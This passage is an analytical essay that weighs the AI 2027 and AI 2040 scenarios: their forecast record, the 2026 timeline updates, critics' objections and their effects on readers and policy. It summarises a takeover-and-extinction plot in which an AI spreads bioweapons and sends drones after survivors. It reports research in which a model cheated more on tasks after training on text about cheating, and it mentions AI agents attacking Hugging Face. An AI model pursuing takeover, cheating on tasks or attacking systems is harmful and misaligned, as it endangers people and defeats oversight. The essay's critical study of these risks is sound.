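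If the model was mostly a check, as this defence holds, its flaws don't discredit the story, but its charts and simulations don't support it much either. The story then rests on the judgement of some well-informed people, and the natural way to assess that judgement is to look at their track record.

### The record

The AI 2027 website credits Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, as well as sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. The story overestimated some developments and underestimated others. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda turned out less effective than he had feared. The story also had AI reaching expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most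 human players in 2022.

It is less clear how far this record carries over to AI 2027. Kokotajlo has said that the newer story feels more speculative to him than the older one did when he wrote it. For the 2021 story, he only had to extend fairly ordinary trends, not predict a takeoff. He thought it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the older story does now.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. They raised this to about 75% in July after a preliminary look at newer data. Behind the average, the results varied a lot:

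- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in June 2025 in the story. OpenAI was worth that much in October.

The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Treating each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category first, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors consider that a worse indicator. At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimate that it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

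The most important result was on how much AI speeds up AI research, because the story's ending depends on it. Progress here was well behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the story. Averaging this result with those for revenue and data centres makes the record look better than it was on AI research speed.

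Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, but they were grading their own predictions. For example, they graded a passage about coding agents that take instructions through Slack or Teams as right in spirit, while noting that people didn't use those apps for this especially often. Political predictions are even easier to grade selectively, since a sympathetic reader will remember the ones that fit. The most important political events in the story, such as China merging its AI companies' efforts and stealing a model, come after 2025, so the grading didn't cover them.

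### The acceleration in 2026

The authors' forecasts moved sharply during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new data on time horizons and partly from Kokotajlo's decision, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

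The larger change came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

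The part of the story that had looked furthest behind in February looked ahead of schedule by November. This counts in favor of the scenario but against the authors' forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration this large, so the change would have surprised someone who had studied the model more than someone who had read only the 2025 story.

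METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. A more basic objection, from Tadepalli (2026) in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that the assessment concerns AI that automates AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, to AI that beats experts at everything, because progress in other fields may need data that is slow to collect. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that step.

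The disagreement is now narrower than it was in 2025, though. In a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research in 2027 slightly more likely than not. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Neither considered the gap huge.

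Marcus's doubts from 2025 have held up unevenly. He thought agents were unlikely to truly advance AI research by the end of that year, and he has a case on that date, since the authors' own grading found the speed-up behind schedule. But he also expected such agents to stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years, and that was wrong. Removing one of the eight longshots from his multiplication leaves 0.05⁷, which is still less than one in a billion. The result stays that small because the multiplication treats the steps as independent. In reality, several of them depend on how fast AI improves, so when one comes true, the others should look more likely too.

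In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus still rejects the scenario's ending, human extinction by 2030. His view is consistent with METR's figures, which are about how quickly companies improve their models and have no bearing on whether an AI could kill everyone.

### The extinction step

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he complains that scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how it becomes misaligned, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. His main example is AI 2027. Its passage on extinction, which Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, takes three sentences to describe the AI spreading a dozen slow-acting biological weapons through major cities,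 setting them off with a chemical spray and sending drones after the survivors.

Kaveh objects that in the physical world, unlike in chess, one can't be sure that the better player will win without knowing the moves. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and somebody is likely to notice preparations for a simultaneous attack on the whole world.

The story explains part of this. By 2030 the AI has the trust of governments and has been building robot factories in the open, so it doesn't have to assemble an industrial base in secret. But AI 2027 gives no comparable account of how the weapons could infect almost everyone unnoticed and then kill nearly all of them on cue, and the careful estimates of computing power earlier in the story don't support this step.

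A defender could also drop the claim that everyone dies and keep the claim that AI takes over. By the conjunction rule, a takeover is at least as probable as a takeover in which everyone dies. Kaveh's points about logistics would then matter much less, because an AI that people trust with their factories and armies can make a lot of progress toward a takeover without attacking anyone.

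## How the scenarios affect readers and policy

AI 2027 found readers far outside the small field that had argued over Christiano's post. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 views of an interview that Kokotajlo and Alexander gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo went on a New York Times podcast and the conservative host Glenn Beck's show. By August 2026, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the readership in the millions in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo. The story is about 50 pages long, though, so many of those people probably didn't finish it.

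The best-known reader is US Vice President JD Vance. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in May 2025, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Soon afterwards he interviewed Vance, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, and Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper but skipped the podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China carried on, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

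This answer could count as a success for AI 2027, because a vice president discussed a pause without dismissing it, or as a failure, because the arms race was his reason for doubting that a pause would work. But American officials were worrying about losing to China in technology long before 2025, so Vance could have given the same answer without reading the scenario. He also expected AI to change the economy fairly slowly, citing bank tellers, who by his account are more numerous today than when cash machines arrived. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots. Although he had read AI 2027, he apparently didn't accept its main claim, which is about speed.

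Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). In his opening statement, he asked for much more transparency from AI companies and suggested that they cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. The fame of AI 2027 may have helped him get the invitation, but he didn't mention the story there. He relied instead on a recent incident in which about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

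The effects of AI 2040 are just as hard to trace. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, Kokotajlo described a petition that about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed after the scenario came out. The signers wanted the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries, and OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the idea. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging but didn't claim that AI 2040 had caused it. The timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

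The scenarios most clearly affect people who already follow AI closely, because a story with dates gives them something specific to dispute. In the first weeks after AI 2027 was published, Diego Basch bet its team $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet the team $800 against $100 that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. *What Failure Looks Like* was not specific enough for bets like these. Another reader of AI 2027 wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade.

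### What stories do to readers

The standard account of how stories persuade comes from Melanie Green and Timothy Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They use "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, when its events take up all of a reader's attention, feelings and mental images. In several of their experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs that the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. More absorbed readers also marked fewer "false notes", or passages that didn't ring true, when asked to look for them. Green and Brock's explanation is that absorbed readers have less attention to spare for arguing back and less wish to do so.

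Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made little difference to its effect on readers in Green and Brock's work. This is awkward for AI 2027, which relies on a first-page statement that it depicts one of many possible futures. A reader caught up in the plot may not give that statement much weight.

This evidence has limits. Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, so some readers may have been absorbed because they already agreed. The average effect of stories is also modest. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard found correlations of roughly 0.2 between reading a story and holding the beliefs, attitudes and intentions it favours. AI 2027 is also quite unlike a murder story, because its characters are mostly governments, companies and AI models, and even the President is unnamed.

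*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants remained more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

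This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes concluded that attention to long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones. But the experiments measured what people said in a survey after reading headlines, and people can be concerned about something without acting on it.

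In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 respondents to check this. If they are right, AI 2027 is not well suited to mobilising the public. Most of it takes place inside an AI company and the White House, and ordinary people appear mainly as protesters, job seekers and poll respondents.

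Neither team gave its participants AI 2027 to read. A proper test would give one group the story, a second group a plain summary of the same claims and a third group nothing, then ask everyone a few weeks later how likely they think an AI takeover is and which policies they support. Without the second group, one couldn't tell whether the story's plot or just its information had persuaded people.

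Most people will only read a summary of a scenario. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected readers to reduce AI 2040 to a few sentences, and quoted an Axios reporter who had already summarized it as slowing everything down. That summary isn't wrong, but it gives little idea of a scenario in which the economy roughly doubles every year.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes AI 2027 as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This summary omits the scenario's slowdown ending and the uncertainty about dates. But it distorts less than it seems to, because the AI Futures Project introduces AI 2040 by saying that AI 2027 predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

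### Thriller technique and the AI race

Marcus thinks AI 2027 uses writing techniques to persuade readers where it should use argument. He identified some of these techniques with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison. The language starts out fairly neutral, then becomes more emotional and treats the AIs more like people. Where the text should explain how Agent-3 works, it moves to the President and his advisers, who have seen the model in a briefing. The reader believes in Agent-3 because important people in the story do. Graphs and citations make the scenario look like science.

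Marcus is right about the technique, and Green and Brock's results suggest that it could work, but this doesn't show that the scenario's claims are false. Most of the arguments for them are in the research supplements, so someone who reads only the story gets the conclusions without much of the reasoning.

Marcus's second charge is that the authors are speeding up the race to build AI, though he mostly approves of their aim of frightening people into action and slowing it down. AI companies raise money by persuading investors that human-level AI is near, and an independent group is now telling investors the same thing. A plot full of conflict between the US and China also gives hawks in both countries a reason to fund their own country's AI companies.

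Kokotajlo and colleagues say in AI 2027 that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. This would answer a charge of propaganda, but Marcus objects to the scenario's effects, and an accurate forecast can have bad effects. A better reply is that his evidence is thin. He names no investor who put in money because of AI 2027, and the companies needed little help raising it. As the team pointed out in another context, Safe Superintelligence was already worth $30 billion without having made a product.

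Marcus also complains that the story leaves out the possibility of working with China. The complaint is fair for the race ending, the one he discusses, but in the slowdown ending the two countries do discuss a pause. AI 2040 is built around a deal between them.

### Ngo on optimistic forecasts

AI 2040 drew a different objection from Richard Ngo, who had earlier found Christiano's story too vague. The AI Futures Project, which employed Ngo as a part-time consultant, paid him to write up his remaining criticisms for the launch and didn't review them first. Ngo warned readers that being paid didn't make him impartial, but he had little reason to exaggerate his disagreement.

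Ngo calls AI 2040 an "optimistic forecast", meaning something between a prediction and a recommendation. Readers can't easily tell which events the authors want, which they merely accept and which they included for realism. For example, people in the scenario hand ultimate control to AI systems in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a mature science. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, and he couldn't tell from the text whether the authors favour that pace or think nothing slower is politically possible.

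Most of the answers are outside the story. Mowshowitz reports that the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and that Larsen referred readers to a supplement that separates hopes from expectations. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, explains that the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time. He adds that the authors moved a discussion of how to divide up galaxies out of the main text because they worried that it would put off policymakers in Washington. Such decisions are normal in storytelling but cause a problem in a policy recommendation, because a reader who wants to know what the authors recommend for 2040 has to check other sources to learn which parts of the plot aren't recommendations.

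Ngo suggested removing every date after the US and China make their deal. Mowshowitz replied that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have mocked the authors for leaving them out. He may be right about the critics, but many people had already taken the 2027 in the first title as a firm prediction, and putting another year in the second title made the same misreading likely.

Ngo's more important worry is that assuming a race could help cause one. If influential people who care about safety treat US-China rivalry as the starting point, anyone who proposes restraint looks naive, and each government has more reason to expect the other to race. Ngo thinks both governments may become cautious for domestic reasons. Republicans fear that AI will censor them, Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires, and the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control of its population.

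According to Mowshowitz, Larsen answers that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so a scenario has to acknowledge it. Mowshowitz adds that readers would dismiss a story that ignored how little the two countries trust each other. Both points are reasonable, but neither fully answers the objection, because repeating a common belief can reinforce it. Still, the race was a familiar idea long before these scenarios, so they can't be responsible for much of that belief.

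Kokotajlo has since moved towards Ngo's position on policy. In the Lawfare interview he said he may regret that almost nothing important happens in AI 2040 before the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that he also argues Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. If he is right, the US could safely do quite a lot before China agrees to anything, though AI 2040 does not give that impression.

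Some people worry about a more literal self-fulfilling prophecy, in which AI systems trained on stories about treacherous AI learn to behave that way. The AI Futures Project replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that one more story would make little difference and that later training matters more. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which training on documents about Claude cheating on tasks made Claude cheat more, until fairly simple further training removed most of the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study by Cameron Tice and colleagues, is less reassuring. Adding text about misbehaving AI to a model's initial training data made the model misbehave more, and further training weakened this effect without eliminating it.

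### Krier on false coherence

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy and used to work for the UK government, objects to the whole scenario format. The AI Futures Project quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He argues that a scenario fixes certain assumptions and that anyone who discusses it has to work within them. He also says that scenarios mix up what is true, what will happen and what ought to happen, and that the amount of detail gives the result a false sense of coherence. He compares AI 2040 to a highly leveraged bet because it stacks one disputed assumption on another and then recommends drastic policies based on all of them.

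The group rejects much of this as a misreading of the plan. For example, Krier says the plan leaves too little room for trial and error, and they answer that it provides ten extra years for exactly that. They also dispute his remark that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome, saying that while writing AI 2040 they often had ideas they liked that contradicted another part of the story, and had to choose which to keep.

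Writing a scenario helps remove contradictions, but that doesn't answer the charge of false coherence, because the parts of a story can fit together perfectly even when its assumptions are wrong. AI 2040, for example, assumes very rapid progress, difficult alignment and AI that easily replaces human workers. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whose comments Mowshowitz collected, says he has no idea whether any of these assumptions is true, yet he was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in what follows from them. A less careful reader could easily mistake that difficulty for evidence that the assumptions are true.

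The AI Futures Project concedes that it blurred description and recommendation. It wishes it had done better, and calls the problem an inherent difficulty of the format. It argues that the alternatives are worse, because most AI policy papers let their writers avoid making any real claims about the future. This is a fair criticism of a lot of policy writing, but it doesn't apply to all non-narrative work. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, for example, makes definite claims about the world by 2070, and readers can reject any one of them without rewriting a story.
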